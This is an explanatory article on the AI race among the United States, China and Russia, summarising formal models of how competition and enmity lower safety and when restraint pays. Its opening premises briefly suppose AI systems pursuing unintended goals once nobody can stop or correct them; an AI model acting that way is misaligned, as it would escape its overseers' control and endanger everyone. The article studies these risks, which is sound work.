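# The AI race between the United States, China and Russia, and whether restraint by one side reduces the risk of catastrophe

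## The argument and the three national AI programmes

The AI race is the competition among countries and the companies based in them to develop and use the most capable artificial intelligence. The United States and China are the main competitors, and Russia takes part mostly through military uses. Governments want advanced AI for economic growth and military power. Many researchers, including some who build it, think it could also cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about whether a country that chooses to slow down makes one less likely.

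Much of the debate is about systems that do not exist yet. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI far more capable than that. A few people hold that AGI has already arrived. The step from AGI to ASI could be short if AI systems take over designing their successors, a process known as an intelligence explosion. Companies today sell frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which take enormous amounts of computing power, or compute, to train.

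### The argument in steps

People put the argument in many ways, but most versions rest on four premises.

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. AI systems might pursue goals that their makers did not intend, at a point when nobody can any longer stop or correct them (loss of control). People might misuse AI, for instance to make a biological weapon. Or AI might help to bring on a war between great powers.
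2. Competition leaves less time for safety. Each competitor speeds up, or spends less on safety, because it fears that the others will get ahead. This is a race dynamic.
3. Some societies constrain their developers less than others do. Law, courts, a free press, elections, whistleblowers and public protest can expose or stop a reckless developer, and these societal constraints are weaker in some countries than in others.
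4. The least careful competitor can set the risk for everyone. A pandemic or an uncontrolled AI system would not stay in the country that produced it.

Some people conclude that the more careful competitors should slow down, because their speed is part of what frightens their rivals. Others conclude from the same premises that the careful ones must stay ahead, because if they slow down and their rivals do not, the least worried competitor will build the most powerful systems. Neither conclusion follows from the premises alone, because they leave out how rivals would respond. If rivals also slow down when the leader does, everyone gains time, but if they carry on, the leader may only have changed who builds the most powerful systems first.

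In this debate, restraint means developing or releasing AI more slowly than one could, or with added safeguards. Unilateral restraint does not depend on what rivals do, while conditional restraint lasts only as long as rivals also hold back or a lead over them remains. A lead is the number of months by which one side reaches a given level of capability before another. Pacing slows the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, but unlike a halt, it does not stop development. When restraint depends on a rival's conduct, the parties need verification, a way to check that the other is keeping the agreement.

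Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for staying ahead in June 2024. He argued that a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to get safety right, then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues find several gaps in this argument. China would have to stand by while the United States reached superintelligence, and then either accept American terms or be defeated with tolerable losses. An American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. And the plan depends on a US government that wants a safety regime, but in their view the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would share human aims. Aschenbrenner also had a stake in the matter. Soon after publishing, he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, according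 to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, tried in September 2026 to combine the two conclusions. He called for pacing, but wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian rivals, since Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, and the curbs on Chinese rivals that Amodei favours would benefit it commercially. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large the lead must be and got no clear answer, though the implicit one seemed to be "the larger, the better". If no lead is ever considered large enough, the conditional restraint Amodei proposes would never begin.

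*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents conflicting views on the premise about competition and safety. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues that companies already cut corners, and notes that the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow them to relax safeguards if others do. Companies used to hold some finished models back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had days or weeks. Brundage accepts that more practised safety teams explain part of that change, but companies kept releasing models with known faults. Sarah Kreps, a scholar of international relations, thinks the greater danger is a long, unclear approach to AGI during which states misjudge one another, so faster and more visible progress might be safer. But Kreps assumes enough openness for governments to follow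 each other's progress, and a race tends to promote secrecy. Her argument also concerns war between states, so it offers little to a developer who does not know how to control the system it is building.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a formal counterpart to the claim about the least careful competitor. It considers a group of agents, any one of whom can take a step that affects them all. Each agent judges, with some error, whether the step would do good. The step happens if even one agent goes ahead, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate of the step's value, which tends to be too high. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century, but it took only one, the grazier Thomas Austin, who thought in 1859 that a few would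 do little harm.

In the model, *V* is the true value of the step, and each of *N* agents perceives *V* plus an independent random error with cumulative distribution function *F*. When *V* is negative, a single agent wrongly takes it for positive with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). The probability that at least one of them does so is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

Suppose that *V* is −1 and that the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten. All the agents in the model want the common good and none is reckless. They differ only in the random errors in their estimates, so the curse would affect AI developers even if none of them cared about winning. A race gives them a further motive to go ahead.

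Suppose the step is training an AI system that is in fact too dangerous to train, and ten developers could take it. If one of them gives up the option, the chance that someone trains the system falls from 82% to 79%. Unilateral restraint therefore reduces the risk only slightly, and by even less if the developer that withdraws was the most careful of the ten. Staying ahead does not reduce it at all unless the leader uses its lead to stop the others or to give them a safe method. Rendall and colleagues call this last possibility the flipside of the curse, because one state that learns how to align AI with human aims and shares what it knows can make every programme safer. As a precedent, they cite the United States sharing information with the Soviet Union during the Cold War about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

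The figures probably overstate the effect of the number of developers. Real developers read each other's research and see much of the same evidence, so their errors are not independent. The more similar their errors are, the less the number of developers matters.

The curse can also work in reverse when a step needs everyone's consent, because any one party can block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the veto in the UN Security Council as an example. An AI treaty that needed every major power to agree would have the same weakness.

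Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which an agent in such a situation requires a higher estimated value before acting alone. In one version of the model, two agents should each act only if the estimated value exceeds 0.54, and four agents only if it exceeds 1. A reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, cites their concession that the historical record does not support the principle. That is a fair objection to conformity as a general rule, but it has less force when the principle is applied to irreversible steps, where Bostrom and colleagues say the problem is sharpest, because a record made up mostly of recoverable mistakes is little evidence about irreversible ones.

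### Who builds frontier models

Private companies build the American frontier models. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available ones come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with SpaceX's AI arm and Meta also near the front. The leading Chinese developers are also companies: Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and the technology group Alibaba. Rankings change quickly. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one firm's index in July 2026 and dropped to ninth by mid-September, as American companies released newer models. Chinese models have stayed some months behind the best American ones, partly because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China.

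Chinese developers publish many of their best systems as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) regards this as a deliberate strategy, backed by Chinese state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent. It also attributes much of China's apparent progress to distillation, which here means training Chinese models on the outputs of stronger American ones. The committee's first recommendation is to build an American alternative, so it is arguing for a policy as well as reporting facts. Still, if it is right about distillation, China's speed depends partly on the most advanced American models, and an American slowdown would slow China too.

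No Russian company competes at the frontier of AI, but Russia still adds to the danger, chiefly through its weapons and its opposition to binding rules on them. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage other countries' AI projects, because it cannot otherwise compete.

### How the talk of a race began

American fears of losing to China date from 2017, when China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon compared the contest with the space race in a sponsored magazine article. Also in 2017, the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.

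Companies soon used the idea. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, when Facebook was in trouble over its handling of personal data, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, warned the Senate that restrictions would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Amodei disagreed at the time, warning in 2017 that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen", according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*.

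The Biden administration acted on this fear in October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Some officials came to believe that the first country to reach AGI would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a superiority that no rival could reverse. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs. A few months later, Katzke and Futerman (2025) observed in *The Manhattan Trap* that the proposal had had little influence on military or industrial policy. Most politicians wanted a general technological advantage over China rather than AGI specifically.

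Politicians in both American parties describe AI as a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Republican senator Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Maria Cantwell on the need to beat China, both from the same hearing in May 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, and White House adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. On safety, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has written that the real threat is letting any other nation set the global standard.

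### Whether a race to superintelligence exists

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argues that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and remains one in important respects. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage in which he writes that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He argues that the strong form of the story comes almost entirely from the West, often from people who stand to profit from it. He does see a race to AGI, but between companies, most of them American.

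Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence is about Chinese priorities. He and the researcher Kristy Loke reported in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, that its leaders had not made AGI a national target, and that there was no sign of a Manhattan-type project. An article in Transformer adds evidence from 2026. It reports that China's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 contains only a pledge to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also has not gathered the country's compute in one place, which a Manhattan-type project would require. The article is not independent support, since its author wrote the underlying paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh. It also discloses that Transformer's main funder,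 Coefficient Giving, funded some of the institutions that shaped Biden's China policy, which the article criticises.

Rendall and colleagues are more guarded, writing that China "does not yet appear bent on" a race to superintelligence, at least in public. They see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they note that the United States has itself raced inconsistently, loosening its chip controls to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

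Most of the evidence against this picture is recent. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that AI was the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. When Anthropic released Mythos, a system that finds security flaws in software, Beijing pressed Chinese companies to match it, and Z.ai said in August that it had done so. Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie told employees in July that the company would spend two years on AI that can improve itself, which is the mechanism of an intelligence explosion. He also promised billions of dollars for safety. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reports that DeepSeek hopes to at least double every department to become a "driving force" in AGI. China's foreign ministry dismissed American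 talk of a slowdown as "fearmongering" meant to hobble a rival.

At least one leading Chinese company now aims at self-improving AI, and the state wants parity with the United States, but neither fact amounts to a state project to build superintelligence. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes a government determined to have AI that it can monitor and steer at every level of the economy, which is a different contest from a race to superintelligence. However, the case that China lacks interest in superintelligence rests largely on public plans, which are weak evidence of what a secretive government might do in private.

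Fear of falling behind is enough to drive a race, even among competitors with different goals, and American companies create that fear in one another. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. Beijing's response to Mythos looks like that of a follower that speeds up when the leader does. If so, American acceleration causes Chinese acceleration, whatever either government thinks about superintelligence. It does not follow that China would slow down if America did.

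### Three dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues worry that the story could be self-fulfilling, since China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that the United States is racing. They see three dangers in that.

At most one side can win a race to superintelligence, and it might not be the United States. Some people want America to race because they think a Chinese victory would be terrible, but racing would also make the contest fiercer and losing it worse.

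A race might also lead to war. Military AI shortens the time for decisions in a crisis, and a weak state might hand its nuclear launch decisions to a machine, as the Soviet "dead hand" system partly did. AI is harder to count than missiles, so two sides could each expect to win. A government might strike first if it saw its rival on the verge of a decisive advantage. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place for a crisis to begin. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could disarm a nuclear power, because nobody could test such a strike in advance and the defender has decoys and other cheap countermeasures. If he is right, a lead in AI is worth less than the competing governments think. Karl Mueller replies in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of a disarming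 strike could start a war as readily as a justified one.

The gravest danger is loss of control, which would harm the winner too. A race leaves less time, money and staff for research on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. It also makes rivals less willing to cooperate on safety and keeps the public from learning about the risks. How much risk officials would accept depends on how bad they think defeat would be. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that a government that finds second place unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

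## A model of how competition lowers safety

Competition may leave less time for safety. How much less depends on how far ahead the leader is and how badly each side wants to avoid second place. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of these factors. Most later models of AI races extend or challenge it.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect the risk, because only the winner builds an AI.

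A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. A team that believed it was "better dead than Red" would have an enmity above 1, a case that Armstrong and colleagues leave out.

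Capability and safety are measured on the same scale, where one unit is the speed a team gains by dropping every precaution. If dropping them all would save a developer ten months, a lead of 0.2 is two months.

### Two teams that know each other's capabilities

Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. To overtake, it needs the higher score, so its own safety must be below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then also just below *s* − Δ. Overtaking pays only if

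*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore take precautions up to Δ/*e*, its lead divided by enmity, without tempting the follower to overtake. It has no reason to take fewer, since extra safety raises its payoff as long as it stays in front. Its safety therefore equals Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, which is the formula Armstrong and colleagues give. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its choice alone, the follower's precautions keep it just close enough to the leader to stop the leader from adding more.

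With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose 0.6, the follower could overtake with a safety just under 0.4. The follower would prefer this to waiting, which would give it a payoff of only 0.3. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With a lead of 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses complete safety, and there is no disaster. In a dead heat, any enmity reduces safety to zero.

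In the model, Amodei's claim that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead holds only when enmity is 1 and the follower takes no precautions. On the ten-month scale, a leader with a two-month lead and an enmity of 0.5 spends four months on precautions. It can do so because the follower also fears a disaster and spends two months on precautions of its own. If China's leaders would much rather see a safe American victory than a disaster, the United States could slow down by more than its lead.

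Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead must be. Under the formula, it must equal enmity, and a larger lead adds no safety. Halving enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead, so a policy that doubles the lead but also doubles the rival's enmity doesn't improve safety.

### More teams, and more knowledge

To compare races in general, Armstrong and colleagues assign each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is large, capability mostly decides the race, and skimping on safety helps little. They then solve the game under three assumptions about what the teams know.

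If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level, *s*. A team that lowers its safety slightly, by ε, raises its chance of winning by about ε/*μ*, and each victory it takes from a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of races it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1. If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), also capped at 1. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety is Δ/*e*, as before, where Δ is its lead over the second-best team.

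The formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1:

| Teams | *μ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Extra teams raise the risk in every column. A team that knows nothing is less likely to win when it has more rivals, so it has less to lose by making its own victory riskier. When everyone knows everything, a larger field tends to put the runner-up closer behind the leader. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Extra teams can then help, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals. With an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* at 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1%. A more recent model by Bueno de Mesquita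 and colleagues, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises, supports the general rule. In that model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed.

Surprisingly, the risk can be higher when teams know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, and that quickly becomes rare as *μ* grows. When teams know all the capabilities, even a very strong leader cuts corners on safety if the runner-up is close, and close races become rare more slowly. In the table, doubling *μ* cuts the risk for two teams from 33% to 8% when each knows only its own capability, but only from 42% to 23% when each knows both. Knowing both can instead lower the risk when skill matters little and enmity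 is low. With *μ* and enmity both at 0.5, two teams run a 67% risk if each knows both capabilities and a 78% risk if each knows only its own.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were close to complete ignorance, the safest condition in the model, since nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Public rankings now compare the leading models, so the race has moved away from that condition. Verification could move it further, because an inspector who confirms that a rival is holding back may also learn how close the rival is to success. But the model leaves out the main benefit of inspection, which is to make an agreement possible, because its teams cannot make agreements.

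### When the better team can lose

In *Racing to the Precipice* the highest score always wins. Research involves more luck than that, so Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, gave the weaker side a chance. In their model of two states, a state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a score advantage of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if it is 5 and 88% if it is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches Δ/*e*, which confirms the result above as a special case.

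More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a little corner-cutting greatly increases the chance of winning. Decisiveness also affects whether it is safer for capabilities to be public or private. In one set of simulations, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge was riskier when decisiveness, *m*, was above about 6, and safer below that. Two states that know they are level are strongly tempted to cut corners in a decisive race, but the temptation fades quickly as luck matters more.

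Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Better information would have calmed that race, but it sped up the one for satellites. President Eisenhower had given satellites a low priority until the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed how close the two programmes were. These cases show that governments speed up when they think they are behind or level, but are weaker evidence that governments also cut safety.

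The race to build an atomic bomb became more decisive as scientists learned what a bomb required. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 there was less uncertainty, and American spending grew enormously. If extra compute now brings predictable gains in AI capability, the AI race is also more decisive than it was in 2013, and openness and a narrow lead are both more dangerous.

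Two extensions fit AI better than the basic model. In the first, the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster, so each state benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer. In the second, one state is less concerned about a disaster than the other, and the more concerned state lowers its own safety to keep up. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that autocracies are less concerned, by analogy with research on military casualties, which is weak evidence for a claim about AI.

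### A follower with little to lose

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a bigger lead never makes the leader less safe, because a follower that cannot overtake does no harm. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, shows how a lead can make matters worse. In its model, two states progress over time through three levels of knowledge about a technology. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deployment can fail, succeed or cause a shared disaster, and only a state at the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk.

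A follower is most dangerous when it is still behind, has technology good enough to win, and is strongly averse to losing, because it then gambles on a system it does not yet understand. A follower that is hopelessly behind waits, and one that has caught up can deploy a version it understands fairly well. Under suitable conditions, the outcome depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that the follower's current technology would end the race. If this product is high, an unequal race is more dangerous than a tie. If it is lower, a tie is more dangerous, and if it is very low, both states wait rather than take a risk.

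China's developers are some months behind and have capable models, so they could be the dangerous follower if enmity is high enough. American chip controls would then lower the risk only if they pushed China so far back that it stopped trying. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their result to decide whom to help or hinder. More enmity never makes a race safer in their model, and they think that reducing it may work better.

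They also found that safety research can make a disaster more likely. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3, the two states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage if each attempt carries a risk of disaster below about 17%. If the risk is above about 20%, they hold those versions back until they understand them fully. Research that cut the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, though a large enough cut would still lower it.

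Some evidence suggests that people behave like the anxious follower. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) had 338 people play repeated races in pairs. In each round a player chose a safe move, which advanced one step, or an unsafe one, which advanced one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe move raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players were much more likely to choose the unsafe move if their rival had just done so. Being behind also seemed to encourage it, but that effect was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose the unsafe move no less often than those facing 60%.

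That gives qualified support to the idea of a race dynamic. The results supported neither of the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance, and they found the effect of a rival's choices only in a later exploration of the data. The setback also affected only the player who took the risks, whereas the main fear about AI is a disaster that would affect everyone.

### When the catastrophe cancels out

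It seems natural to expect that a large enough shared disaster would frighten everyone into stopping. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first released in December 2025, argues that it would not. Two states are close to deploying AGI. It is worth *V* if it works and costs *I* to deploy, and it is safe with probability *π*. If it is not safe, each state suffers a loss of *D*, whichever of them deployed it. The state that comes second gets a share, *S*, of the prize. The expected payoffs are:

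- for the first to deploy, (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- for the other, *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large *D* is. But a state that deploys can expect to gain only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*). Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where each state deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

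Suppose the winner takes everything, AGI has an even chance of being safe, deployment costs 10 and a disaster costs each side 100. The thresholds are then 20 and 120. If AGI is worth 60, the first to deploy expects to lose 30 and the other expects to lose 50. Each would therefore rather deploy first, even though neither would lose anything if both held back. Raising the cost of disaster to 1,000 moves the upper threshold to 1,020 but leaves the lower one at 20, so the larger catastrophe widens the suicide region without deterring either side.

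Nuclear deterrence works differently. A state that holds its fire can expect to survive, so the worse a war would be, the stronger its reason to wait. Tan also concludes that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that alarms everyone, would not slow the race by itself, since it would only raise estimates of a cost that cancels out. Sharing the prize would help. In the example, if the loser were guaranteed about 45% of the prize, neither side would deploy until deployment was worthwhile for both sides together.

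A state's choice depends heavily on what it expects to happen if it waits. Tan compares going first with going second, but not with a world in which nobody deploys, because the race is already under way and the rival will not stop. This assumption is reasonable for a rival about to deploy, but it rules out the possibility that restraint might change the rival's mind. Tan notes that in a RAND model of an earlier stage, when states are still deciding whether to race, restraint can be stable if the expected harm outweighs the advantage of being first.

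The cancellation also requires both states to be equally likely to deploy safely. If they are not, and the winner takes everything, the advantage of going first is

*π*(own) × *V* − *I* + *D* × (*π*(own) − *π*(rival)).

Tan applies this to a state that believes it is safer than its rival. Two rivals can both believe this, but at least one of them must be wrong. The worse the potential disaster, the more reason such a state has to race, and Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all defended their own participation in similar terms, which also suit their commercial interests.

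The same formula can also give a state reason to wait. In the example, suppose a state puts its own chance of deploying safely at 50% and its rival's at 60%. It should wait if its loss from the disaster would exceed 200. A rival that took longer would probably be safer, since Tan assumes that safety improves with research time. A larger catastrophe can therefore lead a state to wait if it trusts its rival's precautions, but it pushes the state to race if it does not trust them.

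### One winner, one choice and a price for safety

The assumption of a single winner fits a race to a decisive advantage better than it fits today's market, in which several companies sell frontier models and often overtake one another. But the model's enmity term accounts for part of this difference. If the runner-up keeps its customers, its territory and its nuclear deterrent, it loses less when a rival wins, and the leader can take more precautions. Fearon's doubt that AGI could disarm a nuclear power is therefore a reason to think that enmity should be lower than governments suppose.

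A more serious simplification is that every side chooses its level of safety once, at the same moment, so none can respond to another's restraint. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, suppose the leader could commit first to complete safety and the follower believed it. The follower could then win with a safety just under 0.8 and would have no reason to go lower, so the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to about 20%. The leader would lose the race, but its expected payoff would still be 0.4. With an enmity of 1, the risk would fall from 80% to about 20%, but the leader's payoff would fall from 0.2 to zero, so it would refuse to commit.

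Unilateral restraint thus lowers the risk in this example, though the rival wins. The risk falls only because the follower uses the extra time for safety. A follower that was habitually careless, or was also racing someone else, might not do so.

Developers can also change speed more than once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that both earn profits and continuously adjust their pace. They find that a high enough risk of shared disaster rules out permanent racing, the reverse of Tan's result. In their model, the danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research, so a leader that pauses makes itself safer. They also find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, whereas secrecy often helps in a race decided by a single choice.

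Arguments against racing depend heavily on the remaining assumption, that safety slows developers down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) relies on it and cites Armstrong and colleagues, among others, as supporting it. But they built the trade-off into their model by subtracting safety from capability, so their results cannot be evidence for it. Some precautions do take time, such as months of testing before release. Others may make a system more useful, such as research that makes it follow instructions more reliably, and a developer would take those in any race.

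How much safety work slows a team down matters as much as how long its lead is. If each unit of safety slowed the leader down half as much, it could have twice as much safety with the same lead. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, its safety would rise from 0.4 to 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%. But the model also assumes that a team can achieve complete safety by going slowly enough, and nobody yet knows how to do that for superintelligence. If the best available methods still left a 30% chance of disaster, even a leader with no rivals would face that risk whenever it deployed, and extra time would help only if researchers used it to find better methods.

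## Models of when restraint serves the one who restrains

A competitor that slows down may make everyone safer and still end up worse off. In a prisoner's dilemma it always does, because each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would gain if neither raced. A trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, can look the same from outside, but each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does and races only if it expects the other to race. Both sides therefore want to keep a treaty if each believes the other will, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each has a reason to cheat.

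### How the cost of disaster changes the game

One simple model can produce either game. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, consider two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace with less attention to risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI, and it gets a payoff of *A* while the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of building it, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c* to reflect the added danger of catastrophe.

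Suppose that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25. If *c* is 1, the expected payoffs are as follows, with country 1's first in each cell:

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Accelerating earns a country 7 instead of 6 if its rival holds back, and 5 instead of 3 if its rival accelerates. Both therefore accelerate and get 5, when they could have had 6. Now suppose that *c* is 3:

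| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

A country now does better to hold back if its rival holds back, but it still does better to accelerate if its rival accelerates. This makes the game a trust dilemma instead of a prisoner's dilemma. The change happens when *c* exceeds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), the gain a country can expect from accelerating alone, before counting the danger. That gain is 2 here.

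Racing remains stable however large *c* becomes, because a country whose rival accelerates loses *c* whatever it does, so *c* cancels out of its decision. The same cancellation produces Tan's "suicide region", but in this model the rival may also hold back, and then the full loss from disaster counts against racing. The payoffs imply that a country should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is above (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*. As *c* rises from 3 to 20, this threshold falls from 67% to 10%, so the country needs less trust in its rival.

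Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries agree about the danger. If instead one puts *c* at 1 and the other at 3, the less worried country accelerates whatever the other does, and the more worried one accelerates too if it foresees this. In this model, persuading one government that AI is dangerous therefore does little good until the other is also persuaded.

In a second version of the model, the countries choose again in every round, and AGI arrives in each round with some fixed probability. Until then they earn interim returns from lesser AI, which matter most while AGI is remote. With *c* at 1 and a 10% chance of AGI per round, two countries that will each stick to one pace can both hold back if doing so earns 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. With a 50% chance, it must earn 1 more. But faster development would usually raise current profits too, which would make racing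 more attractive. If accelerating alone earned an extra 0.1 per round, and the chance of AGI were 10%, *c* would have to exceed 2.9 rather than 2. Countries can also sustain restraint by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other side accelerates, but only if each can detect what its rival is doing.

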